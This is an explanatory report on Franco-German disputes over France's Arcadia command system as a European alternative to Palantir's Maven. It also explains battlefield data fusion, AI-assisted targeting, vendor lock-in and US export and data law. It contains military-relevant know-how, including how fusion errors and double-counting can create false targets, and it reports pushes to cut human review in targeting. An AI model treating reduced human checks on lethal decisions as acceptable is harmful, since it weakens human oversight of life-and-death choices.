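# Germany's doubts about Arcadia, the French-led rival to Palantir for military AI

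## The July 2026 agreement and the September dispute

Arcadia is an AI-supported command system that the French armed forces are developing with several companies. France presents it to allies as a European alternative to the Maven Smart System, the command software that NATO bought from the American company Palantir in 2025. On 17 July 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed that Germany and France would study a shared European system for military data, and their declaration mentioned Arcadia. On 3 September, Politico reported that German officials had expressed doubts about Arcadia in internal government notes.

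The French government wants neighbouring countries to adopt Arcadia instead of American software. German officials fear that doing so would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, so the German government wants a German platform that can exchange data with Arcadia.

### Palantir, and why European governments want something else

Founders of PayPal, including Peter Thiel, started Palantir in 2003. According to a news profile, *Palantir wants to ‘defend the West,’ but the West is wary* (2026), the company began with CIA backing and adapted an idea from PayPal's fraud detection into software that sifts intelligence data for threats. Maven, its data-fusion software for armed forces, combines reports from many sensors and databases into one consistent account of a battlefield. Commanders then work from a common operational picture, a shared and continually updated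 map of forces and events. According to a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, the Pentagon has made Maven its core military software and used it in the 2026 war with Iran, and Ukraine uses it widely against Russia.

Europeans object to Maven because it belongs to a company under American jurisdiction at a time when European governments are unsure of Washington, not because it fails to work. Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened to leave NATO, according to the Reuters report *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) in The Straits Times, and the United States is scaling back its military presence in Europe. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Merz called Europe's excessive dependence on America "self-inflicted" and said Europe would end it as soon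 as it could, according to The National's *Germany and France push to close Europe's defence gap* (2026).

Washington ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models on national-security grounds. Startmag, citing Bloomberg, reported that the order had intensified French concerns. Although the order did not involve Maven, a European army running Maven, also an American program, would have to fear a similar cutoff. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, decided to leave Palantir for the French firm ChapsVision. "We cannot accept new strategic dependencies in the digital sphere," Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said, as quoted in TRT World's *French spy agency ends Palantir contract in push for digital sovereignty*.

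A separate worry, about data, would remain even if Washington never cut anyone off. Euronews (2026) quoted Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the cyber command of the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces), as saying it was "simply inconceivable at the moment" to let industry staff into the national database. Daum was speaking of industry staff in general, so his objection would also apply to a French supplier whose engineers needed the same access.

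Leaving Palantir means losing some capability, at least for now. NATO's top commander, an American general, told Reuters that he had yet to find another product that could combine such varied data so flexibly. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the alliance's transformation command, has also said that no real European alternative exists. InternetUA's *Франція та Німеччина хочуть створити європейську альтернативу Palantir* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, says Vandier thought Europe's realistic short-term goal was control over its data, not full technological autonomy. That goal is more modest than the one governments usually announce, and it leaves room for foreign software for some years.

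### The declaration of 17 July

The Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026), which Macron and Merz chair together, met at Nörvenich air base in western Germany and adopted conclusions on nuclear deterrence, Ukraine, Iran, Lebanon and armaments. The agreement is the last of eight items on armaments, a short one about data. To foster "data sovereignty", the two countries "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone". In doing so they will consider security, AI and cloud products from both countries, "e.g. the French ARCADIA solution as well as comparable German ...".

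Merz and Macron promise only to examine the digital backbone, and the item contains no budget, deadline, prototype or lead company. The German courtesy translation, *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026), uses *prüfen* (to check or look into), which is no stronger. Other items in the same list make firmer commitments. The two governments "will define" a common standard so that European fighter jets and drones can exchange data. They will take research on networked tank combat as far as a proof of concept, and they "will continue the implementation" of a joint missile early-warning initiative.

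The text also does not define the "digital backbone" that France and Germany are to examine. In computing, a backbone is usually the part of a network that carries everyone's traffic. The two cabinets used the word in roughly that sense on the same day, when the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) described IRIS², the EU's planned communications satellites, as the "data backbone" of a wider European space system. If the term has that meaning here, France and Germany might share networks, storage and security rules while each army ran its own command software on top.

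The German defence ministry (BMVg) described the plan differently. Its press release, *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (2026), says the two countries are examining an AI-supported European data-analysis platform that would fuse information from drones, satellites and radars. This describes something like Maven or Arcadia. The July wording covers both a shared core and a shared command program, though Berlin would find a shared core much easier to accept.

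The phrase "European sovereign" is also ambiguous, and most of the later dispute concerns that ambiguity. In the military sense, digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control its data and software without needing the consent of a foreign company or government. The two governments had published a joint paper on digital sovereignty a month earlier, on 17 June, but the version from Germany's digital ministry, BMDS (2026), opens by saying that it does not aim to address defence. "European sovereign" could therefore mean free of American control, which a French-built system might achieve for the whole continent, or controlled by each state that uses the system, which Arcadia might achieve for France but not for Germany.

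The agreement's sentence on Arcadia names it only as an example, after an "e.g.", and ends with "as well as comparable German solutions", which puts unnamed German products on equal terms with it. The sentence does not oblige Germany to buy, test or help pay for Arcadia, or France to open it to German firms or drop it for a joint design. France still gained something, because Arcadia is the only product named and French officials can show other allies a text that Merz agreed to. The German defence ministry's press release does not name Arcadia. The German Federal Government's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026), a summary of the leaders' press conference, also leaves the backbone out of its main points, though it covers air defence, long-range weapons and the tank maker KNDS.

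Some coverage overstated the agreement. France and Germany had promised only a study, but the headline of *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, from the technology news site TNW, reported a promise to build, and the article treated Arcadia as the starting point. The timing helps explain the official text's caution. The leaders met only weeks after the two countries had scrapped their joint fighter aircraft, and the French presidency wanted to show that they could still work together, according to Reuters' *Franco-German defence cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* (2026). A study gave both governments something to announce without committing either to a supplier.

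### Who speaks for Paris and Berlin

Arcadia was on the agenda for talks between Chancellor Merz and Defence Minister Boris Pistorius in September, according to one of the notes that Politico saw. The defence ministry's State Secretary for Armament and Innovation handles armaments cooperation with France. Among German officials, Daum, the head of the cyber command, has spoken most publicly about the software itself. Daum ruled out buying Maven for the time being and has given the timetable for a replacement.

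In France, the presidency negotiates with the German chancellery, and the armed forces ministry under Catherine Vautrin sponsors Arcadia. Vautrin told the Senate in June that the ministry fully supported the project. The DGA, France's defence procurement agency, handles the contracts, and its deputy head, Alexandre Lahousse, has spoken publicly about suppliers and delivery. The military leadership also supports the general aim. In October the chief of the defence staff said that France could rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data, as quoted in Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026).

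The July declaration also created a regular dialogue between the German state secretary and the head of the DGA, with the two countries taking turns as host. It covers all armaments cooperation between them, so the study of a digital backbone would fit there, although the declaration does not assign the study to anyone. The two officials would have different interests, because the DGA already has a programme to deliver and the German side is still choosing what to buy.

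### From NATO's purchase to the end of 2026

France and Germany struck their agreement in July 2026. On 3 September, the Politico journalists Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali reported on the German notes.

TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* relays the content of the notes from Politico, and TNW had not seen or verified them. It attributes them to the German government without naming a ministry. The German defence ministry declined to comment to Politico, and the French ministry did not respond. The notes are therefore evidence of what some officials in Berlin were advising, not of a declared German policy, although the Bundeswehr's search for its own system is consistent with that advice.

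The main events, in order:

- 2025: NATO bought the Maven Smart System.
- April 2026: Daum ruled out a German purchase of Maven for the time being.
- June 2026: The DGSI decided to leave Palantir. In the same month France was trying out an alternative to the American system in NATO manoeuvres, according to Euronews' *Manœuvres de l’OTAN* (2026).
- 2 July 2026: Vautrin received Pistorius in Paris to prepare the coming council, as recorded in the Ministère des Armées' *Entretien de la ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026).
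- 17 July 2026: Merz and Macron issued the joint declaration.
- 3 September 2026: Politico reported on the German notes.
- 10 September 2026: Reuters relayed an interview in which Daum told the business daily Handelsblatt that the Bundeswehr was evaluating 30 AI tools. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full introduction in 2028.
- 29 September 2026: The French press attended a presentation of Arcadia. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, put its entry into service at the end of 2027 or later.
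- 14 October 2026: Paris had failed to win EU money for Arcadia, according to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026).
- 12 November 2026: News came that Helsing, a Munich defence company, had presented a military analysis platform named Clarity, the subject of *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: Reuters reported that Germany had cut its list to a handful of candidates, without Palantir. Lahousse said that the DGA planned to award at least some Arcadia contracts by the end of the year and to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027.
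- 28 November 2026: The magazine WirtschaftsWoche reported that the arms maker Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom were developing a monitoring platform for operators of critical infrastructure. Rheinmetall already runs a preliminary version for the Bundeswehr, according to the blog post *Ein Palantir mit deutscher Adresse* (2026).

December 2026 is therefore the last month in which the DGA can award its first contracts on schedule. Lahousse gave mid-2027 as the date for Arcadia, while Lausson gave the end of 2027 at the earliest. Lahousse may have meant a first usable version and Lausson general service, or the programme may have both an optimistic timetable and a cautious one. If Lahousse is right, France will have a working system at about the time Germany expects its prototype. If Lausson is right, Arcadia might not enter service until 2028, when Daum expects full introduction in Germany.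 The joint study has no deadline, and unless it moves quickly, both armies will have chosen their software before the two governments finish examining whether to share any.

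## How battlefield data-fusion software works

Maven, Arcadia and the system the Bundeswehr wants all do the same basic job. An army's sensors produce thousands of reports in different formats and of uneven quality, and many concern the same few vehicles, guns and ships. Data-fusion software works out which reports describe the same object, merges them into one list of objects with positions and labels, and passes the list to the staff who plan operations and choose targets.

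### Feeds and the data model

The software draws on many kinds of data. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), a US Army account of a V Corps exercise, lists imagery and map data, intercepted signals, drone video and social-media posts among the inputs that Maven combines. Radars also contribute. In a December 2025 exercise in North Carolina, ground radars and air-defence vehicles tracked helicopters and drones and sent the tracks to a corps headquarters, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*.

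These inputs arrive in different forms. A radar gives a distance, a direction and a time. A drone gives a picture, plus the position and angle of its camera. A patrol gives a sentence, perhaps "two tanks by the bridge". Before anyone can compare the three, the software has to convert them to one coordinate system, one clock, one list of object types, and standard fields for position, likely error, source and secrecy level. This common scheme is the data model, which Palantir and NATO's Maven staff call an ontology. It consists of "objects", such as a vehicle or a unit, and the links between them. Small conversion programs called pipelines fill it with data from each feed.

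Much of the work goes into this step. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst at V Corps, told Blanco that AI tools need definitions, parameters and data libraries that match how a unit really operates, and that without them their outputs risk being "inconsistent or not actionable". If one army's feed records every tracked vehicle as a tank and another's records only main battle tanks, no later calculation will correct the combined count.

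### One vehicle or two?

Suppose a drone locates a vehicle 100 m along a road, with a standard error of 20 m, and a radar locates a vehicle at 160 m, with a standard error of 50 m. The standard error is the typical size of a sensor's errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of readings fall within one standard error of the true position and 95% within about two.

The two readings are 60 m apart. If there is only one vehicle, and the two sensors err independently, the gap between their readings has a standard error of its own:

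$$\sqrt{20^2 + 50^2} \approx 54 \text{ m}$$

A gap of 60 m is about 1.1 standard errors. If both readings came from one vehicle, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 27% of the time, so the readings are compatible with a single vehicle. At the common 5% cut-off, the software would classify the readings as two vehicles only if they were more than about 106 m apart.

Readings that pass this test may still come from different vehicles, because two trucks driving 60 m apart could easily produce the same readings. Fusion programs therefore also compare speed, heading and type, and when many reports and vehicles crowd together, they look for the set of pairings that fits best overall. They also have to project an older reading forward before comparing it with a newer one, since a vehicle moving at 36 km/h covers 100 m in ten seconds.

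Once it has matched the reports, the software estimates the position. It gives each reading a weight equal to the inverse of its variance, that is, one divided by the square of its standard error. The drone's weight is 1/400 and the radar's is 1/2,500, so the drone counts for 86% of the answer and the radar for 14%:

$$\frac{100/400 + 160/2500}{1/400 + 1/2500} \approx 108 \text{ m}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/400 + 1/2500}} \approx 19 \text{ m}$$

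The radar has improved the precision only from 20 m to 19 m. It is useful mainly for independently confirming that something is on the road, and it will keep tracking when cloud blocks the drone's view of the road.

This is the textbook method, not a description of Palantir's code. Because the US military is using Maven, Probasco (2024) deliberately leaves out the system's inner details in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of its development published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

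The method understates the error when it counts one report as two. Suppose the drone's reading reaches headquarters directly and then again in an allied brigade's summary that doesn't name the drone as the source. Software that treats the two as independent will calculate a standard error of 20/√2, or about 14 m. The repeated reading adds no information, so the true error is still 20 m.

False precision then causes further mistakes. Suppose a second drone, also with a standard error of 20 m, reports the same vehicle at 150 m. If the software uses the correct 20 m for the first estimate, the 50 m gap is 1.8 times the combined standard error, and the software merges the reports. If it uses the false 14 m, the gap is just over 2.0 times the combined standard error, which is past the 5% cut-off, and the commander's map shows a second vehicle that does not exist. Attaching a record of origin to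 every report would prevent this by letting the software recognise copies. This is manageable inside one system but much harder between countries, because intelligence services often remove that information before they share anything.

### Where the AI comes in

The first AI step in the chain is image recognition. Developers train models on large collections of pictures, and the models then mark likely vehicles or weapons in new images and video. In Maven, intelligence analysts review these markings, according to Probasco. The models can perform worse when conditions change. Soldiers told Probasco's team that this happened to one algorithm when the weather changed, and the developers then adjusted it.

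Image recognition can also find an object without showing what it is doing there. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the people inside as three farm labourers driving home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. On this account, the model correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to judge quickly, during the raid, who was in it.

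Language models can extract the place, time and object from a written report so that it fits the data model. They can also summarise text, answer questions and draft orders. NATO's version of Maven accepts models from different makers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to NATO (2026). The uses NATO describes are modest so far. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, its Joint Warfare Centre used Maven to automate parts of the script and the simulated enemy's responses.

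AI agents, programs in which a model carries out several steps on its own, could link more steps in the chain. An agent might fetch new images of a bridge, compare them with last week's reports and draft a proposal for a strike. Agents would also create new ways for the double-counting error to occur. If an agent's summary of a drone report goes back into the database as a new document, the next calculation may count it as independent evidence.

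### From the map to the weapon

Staff see the fused data on the map that forms the common operational picture. Each person's view depends on their role and security clearance. Probasco reports that this feature helped the US Army include other NATO members in a 2023 exercise without showing them everything.

In the version of Maven that Probasco studied, an analyst picks out a possible target and the software passes the request up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, the order goes to a unit that can fire. The same system then receives the damage assessments. Without such software, staff do all this by hand, and each handover adds delay and a chance of error.

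People decide at several of these points, but the army chooses how many. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said the system could adapt to however far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. In one case Palantir described, the software sent a target over Link 16, a NATO data network, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile.

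Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who runs AI for NATO's Maven team, favours fewer human steps. In *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, published in the magazine of AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, Lubecke said that machines must communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping some ability to change the course of a fight that is going badly. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may already be happening faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

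Some arithmetic supports the critics. US Army leaders told Probasco they wanted firing units to make a thousand good targeting decisions an hour. Probasco describes a targeting cell of about 20 people. If all 20 did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds to approve or reject a target.

### Project Maven and its growth in the United States

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor helped bring Palantir's data software to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. The software did not yet use AI, but by fusing separate records it revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare. In 2017 the Pentagon put Cukor in charge of a new team, Project Maven, which initially aimed to have AI go through drone video. Google, a technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

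The product therefore grew out of image-recognition models, which many companies supplied, and Palantir's platform, which combines the feeds and hosts the workflow. From 2020 the army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the two together in 90-day cycles, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, according to Probasco, and a separate contractor, ECS Federal, brought them in and sometimes removed them. This matters for the European debate because the army changed its AI suppliers quite freely while keeping the same underlying platform.

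*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formal programme with a settled place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

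### Maven at NATO

NATO adopted Maven quickly. In April 2025 its operational command announced that it would start using the software within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). An official told Janes, the defence publisher, that for technical reasons NATO would not formally test Maven alongside other systems at that year's interoperability exercise. Training began in August 2025. By March 2026 NATO had installed Maven at its main headquarters in Belgium and its joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and the command in Norfolk, Virginia, was next. Norfolk's deputy commander told Janes that month that they were just beginning to understand what the software could do for them.

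Three months later, on 22 June 2026, NATO declared that Maven had reached "full technical operational capability", and the alliance's security board cleared it for the classified network. The declaration means NATO's technical agency judged that the software met the operational command's requirements. It does not measure how much the headquarters' performance has improved. The rollout to subordinate headquarters was still under way in August.

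Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven team, said in June that the team had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year and that military users had built just under 50 applications on it. David also named companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain whose products now connect to it, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. NATO later counted more than 10,000 users. It is less clear how well Maven connects to national systems. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, found that Palantir and the French army openly disagree about whether Maven meets NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards.

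### How much better does it make an army?

The most widely repeated figure is that about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. It comes from Probasco's 2024 study and describes software that is now at least two years out of date. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system, and watched one development exercise. The figure also compares exercises with a real war two decades earlier, and satellites, networks and procedures had all improved in between. Maven may well have saved a great deal of labour, but the comparison does not show that the software alone reduced it a hundredfold. The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, gives a similar figure, 50 analysts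 doing the work of 2,000, without a source.

More recently, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. This shows that the system can work under a heavy load. But Stanley didn't estimate how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit without Maven, or say how many of the 13,000 were correct targets. The army's accounts of its recent exercises are even vaguer. Blanco calls the results at V Corps "immediate and tangible" but provides no measurements.

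The little public evidence available counts against the claim that better software has made targeting more accurate. Project Maven's models reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi, who compared the record of strikes there, found that civilian harm rose after the models arrived and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not show that the models caused the increase, because Washington had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the number of strikes in which Maven played a part is secret.

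Outsiders can learn little about Maven's accuracy from what the Pentagon releases. US Central Command told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether a particular strike was among 85 that one of its officials had linked to AI. The Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, which covers the agency now responsible for the software, is classified, and so is its single recommendation. A European government weighing what it would lose by refusing Maven has good evidence that the software is fast and that soldiers use it, but almost none about how often it is right.

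### The judgement of NATO's commanders

NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, and Admiral Vandier both rate Maven above anything in Europe. Grynkewich praised the variety of data that Maven can combine, according to the November Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Vandier had told Politico in May that "today there is no real competitor for Palantir", as quoted in The Wald Brief.

Vandier's opinion carries more weight here because he is a French admiral and France is trying to sell allies a rival to Maven, while Grynkewich is an American general whose own headquarters runs Maven. Neither cited a side-by-side trial, however, and Vandier qualified his remark with "as far as I know".

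Officials told Reuters that Europe currently lacks an exact equivalent to Maven in scale, in the number of places that use it, and in operational experience. These gaps come largely from Maven's head start, and an army can close them only by putting a rival into service and keeping it there. Europe does have command software. NATO has adopted SitaWare, from the Danish company Systematic, and Ukraine built its own battlefield system, Delta. Admiral Vandier called the contest "a race" and wanted Europeans to offer something relevant within months or years, "not a decade". In the meantime, he argued, NATO should push suppliers to make systems that work together, so that a country unhappy with one could switch.

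### Why the data model matters more than the map

Some parts of the software are easier to replace than others. An army can replace the map on the screen without changing anything beneath it, and NATO can swap one language model for another. The data model and the workflow are harder to replace because every feed, rule and application depends on them.

Whoever chooses the object types, the matching rules and the confidence a model needs before it raises an alert shapes the commander's decision. In the worked example, the software uses a 5% cut-off and treats the drone and radar readings as one vehicle. If someone tightened the rule so that any gap above one standard error meant two vehicles, the same readings would put two on the map. A commander looking at the screen could not tell that the setting had changed.

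Workflow rules can even remove an option altogether. Lubecke explained that when a country gives NATO a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, the Maven team can attach a "not for targeting" tag that keeps the image out of the targeting workflow. This is more reliable than trusting staff to remember the condition, but it works only as long as the system recognises and enforces the tag. If Germany supplied such an image to a system that French engineers maintained, German officials would need a way to check that the rule still worked after each update.

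NATO says it already has this control. David said that the alliance owns all its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update, which he called "full sovereignty". That would rule out many abuses. But a customer that owns its data may still be unable to rebuild the scheme that gives the data meaning. How far it can do so depends on the legal and commercial terms.

Dependence on the scheme also grows with use. The US Marine Corps has ordered its units to file their routine situation reports through a new app inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop. NATO's users had built nearly 50 applications by June, and David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. An army that left would have to convert every feed again, recreate the access rules and tags, rewrite its applications and retrain their users, while still commanding its forces.

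## How a software supplier gains power over an army

A supplier gains power over an army when a system such as Maven is hard to leave. The supplier may also be able to stop the software, change it or read the data inside it, and its government may be able to order it to do any of these. Some of these actions would hurt an army within minutes, while others would take months to do harm, leaving time to find a replacement.

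### Updates and source code

Software companies normally deliver a program in compiled form, which a computer can run but people cannot easily edit. They keep the source code, the text that their programmers write. An army without the source code depends on the supplier for most repairs and new functions.

If the supplier stopped sending updates, the army would notice nothing on the first day. Within weeks, attackers might find security flaws that nobody would fix. Over the following months, new drones and radars would send data in formats that the software could not read, and its image-recognition models would miss vehicles that were not in their training data. A bad update would do harm much sooner. If a new version loosened the rule for matching a drone's reading with a radar's, every commander's map would change as soon as staff installed it.

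An army can catch many bad updates by testing each one on a separate copy, and it can keep the old version ready in case one fails. The usual protection against losing updates is escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The deposit is of little use unless the army's own programmers have practised building a working program from it. Some programs stop when they cannot renew their licence with the supplier's server, so a military buyer also needs a permanent licence that works offline.

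German critics also want to know what the software does. The cybersecurity expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker said that Palantir's "black box" design had intensified scrutiny of the company, according to *Europe's answer to Palantir?*, a report for the broadcaster DW (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026). A right to read the source code would help, but the army would have to inspect it again after every update.

### Servers and engineers

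Whoever runs the servers can suspend an account or switch off a machine within minutes. An army can avoid this danger by running the software on its own servers, but it then has to buy the hardware, including expensive chips for AI models, and defend the buildings. Ukraine copied government records to Amazon's cloud in 2022 because Russian missiles could reach its data centres. An army that hosts its own software therefore needs several sites, some far from the front.

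A supplier can gain as much power through its engineers as through its servers. Engineers often connect the feeds and repair faults, which may require an administrator's account. An engineer with such an account could copy secret reports or change a rule, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the engineers left, the damage would depend on how much the army's own staff had learned from them. Armies can limit the risk of misuse by opening an account for one task at a time, recording each session and giving engineers invented data for their tests. Vice Admiral Daum goes further by refusing to let industry staff into the German database, which requires the Bundeswehr to train enough people of its own.

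### The price of leaving

Vendor lock-in is a situation in which changing supplier costs so much that the buyer cannot credibly threaten to leave. Suppose an army pays €20 million a year for its command software, and a rival offers an equally good product at the same price. Converting the feeds, rewriting the applications and retraining the users would cost €60 million, and the army expects to use the software for six more years. Leaving out interest, the switch costs €10 million a year:

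$$\frac{€60\text{ million}}{6\text{ years}} = €10\text{ million a year}$$

The current supplier can therefore raise its price by almost half before the army would save money by switching. If better data formats cut the switching cost to €12 million, the supplier can raise its price by only €2 million a year, or 10%.

An army's main protection is a contractual right to export everything in a documented format. Besides the raw reports, the export has to include the object types, the links between objects, the access tags and the record of where each report came from, because these give the data its meaning. The army should also load the export into another program once a year, since a right that nobody has tested may fail when it is needed.

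Switching suppliers takes time as well as money, because an army will probably have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while. The Netherlands uses only some Palantir software and still gives itself two years to find a European alternative, according to The Jerusalem Post. A break clause lets a customer legally end a contract early but doesn't reduce the cost of switching.

Lock-in can also spread from one army to its allies. *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads*, a 2026 memo by Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde for the French research institute IFRI, argues that Europe depends entirely on non-European companies for military data platforms, infrastructure and de facto standards. This overstates the dependence, since NATO has also adopted Denmark's SitaWare, but the point about standards is sound. If most allies describe their forces in Maven's object types, other companies will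 build products to fit, and an army outside the system will have to translate its data.

### AI models and export rules

An army can use a language model on the developer's servers or keep a copy on its own. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change or withdraw it at any time, and a government can order the developer to do so, as Washington did when it told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its best models. A copy on the army's own servers keeps working, though it gradually falls behind newer models. NATO's Maven accepts models from several developers, but this helps an army that loses access to one model only if staff have already tested a substitute on their own reports.

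American law can treat an update, a repair or technical advice for military software as an export that needs a licence. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern military goods and know-how, the State Department can suspend or revoke a licence without notice on foreign-policy grounds. Buyers also need its consent before passing the goods to a third country. The Commerce Department regulates less sensitive software under separate rules.

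If Washington revoked the supplier's export licence, updates and engineers' visits could stop the same day, even if the supplier wanted to continue. The copy on the army's servers would still run. A contract with the supplier cannot prevent this cutoff, because it does not bind the US government. A buyer can ask Washington for assurances or choose software without American parts, though a French supplier would still have to obey French export law.

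### The CLOUD Act

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, requires a provider that receives a valid order to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Congress passed it in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to give American prosecutors emails that it stored in Ireland.

The act binds companies that let users send and receive messages, and companies that offer the public storage or computing over a network. These can include European cloud companies that do enough business in the United States to come under the jurisdiction of American courts. The act doesn't bind the customer, and it would not normally cover a company that only sells a program for the customer's own machines. Prosecutors can still use an ordinary subpoena to demand records that such a company controls.

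A provider has possession of data on its own machines and custody of data that it keeps for someone else. Control is the difficult term. Some American courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could obtain them in practice. Three arrangements for the same German military database illustrate the difference:

- An American cloud company stores the database in Frankfurt. The company has possession, and the German location makes no difference.
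- The Bundeswehr stores it on its own servers, and no supplier has an account. The supplier has neither possession nor custody, and almost certainly no control.
- The Bundeswehr stores it on its own servers, but an American supplier's support staff can log in from outside. A court that asks about practical ability might find control.

Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys. The act does not require a provider to decrypt data, so a provider without the keys can hand over only scrambled data. But data-fusion software cannot compare a radar reading with a drone's picture while both are scrambled. The server has to decrypt them in its memory, where whoever runs the machine may be able to read them. Special chips can shield that memory, but the army then has to trust the chipmaker. For data-fusion software, local hosting without outside accounts protects more than encryption does.

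The act is also narrower than many people in the European debate assume. It serves criminal investigations, and prosecutors in practice need a warrant to obtain the content of messages. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime. A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law. Spying on foreign governments comes under other American laws, chiefly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which does not require suspicion of a crime for such targets. Either kind of order would expose the army's secrets but would not stop the software. The army might never find out, because a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer.

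### Ukraine's satellite service

In October and November 2026, Ukraine had trouble with a service from another American company, SpaceX. Its Starshield satellite internet, the military version of Starlink, connects Ukrainian drones and vehicles. On the night of 13 October, moving terminals began losing their connection without warning, and troops cancelled missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The terminals soon worked again at up to about 160 km/h, which is too slow for interceptor drones that chase Russia's faster attack drones. On 24 October, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) recorded stable connections above 400 km/h.

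The October cap was probably deliberate. Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior American official denied that the president had ever made such a request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military and the president decide any limits. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown himself, according to Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026). Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and both could be true if someone in the White House asked for the slowdown and Musk ordered it.

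On 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a 161 km/h speed limit on Starshield had been back for several days along the whole front and over occupied territory (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). A Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, 2026). That may be an exaggeration. The analyst Rob Lee said that some strike drones were flying more slowly and that Russia was intercepting more of them, so at least some missions continued (Altman, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026).

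Nobody has established the cause of the November limit. SpaceX told Altman that "there has been no change". Three days later Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington said SpaceX had called the limit a technical issue, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. Senior Ukrainian officials suspected pressure over the peace talks that American negotiators were then holding with Vladimir Putin. The timing fits that suspicion but does not prove it. The limit was still in force on 24 November, and a week later a senior NATO official could not say who was deciding on the restrictions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026). *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk has since said he restricted only Starlink.

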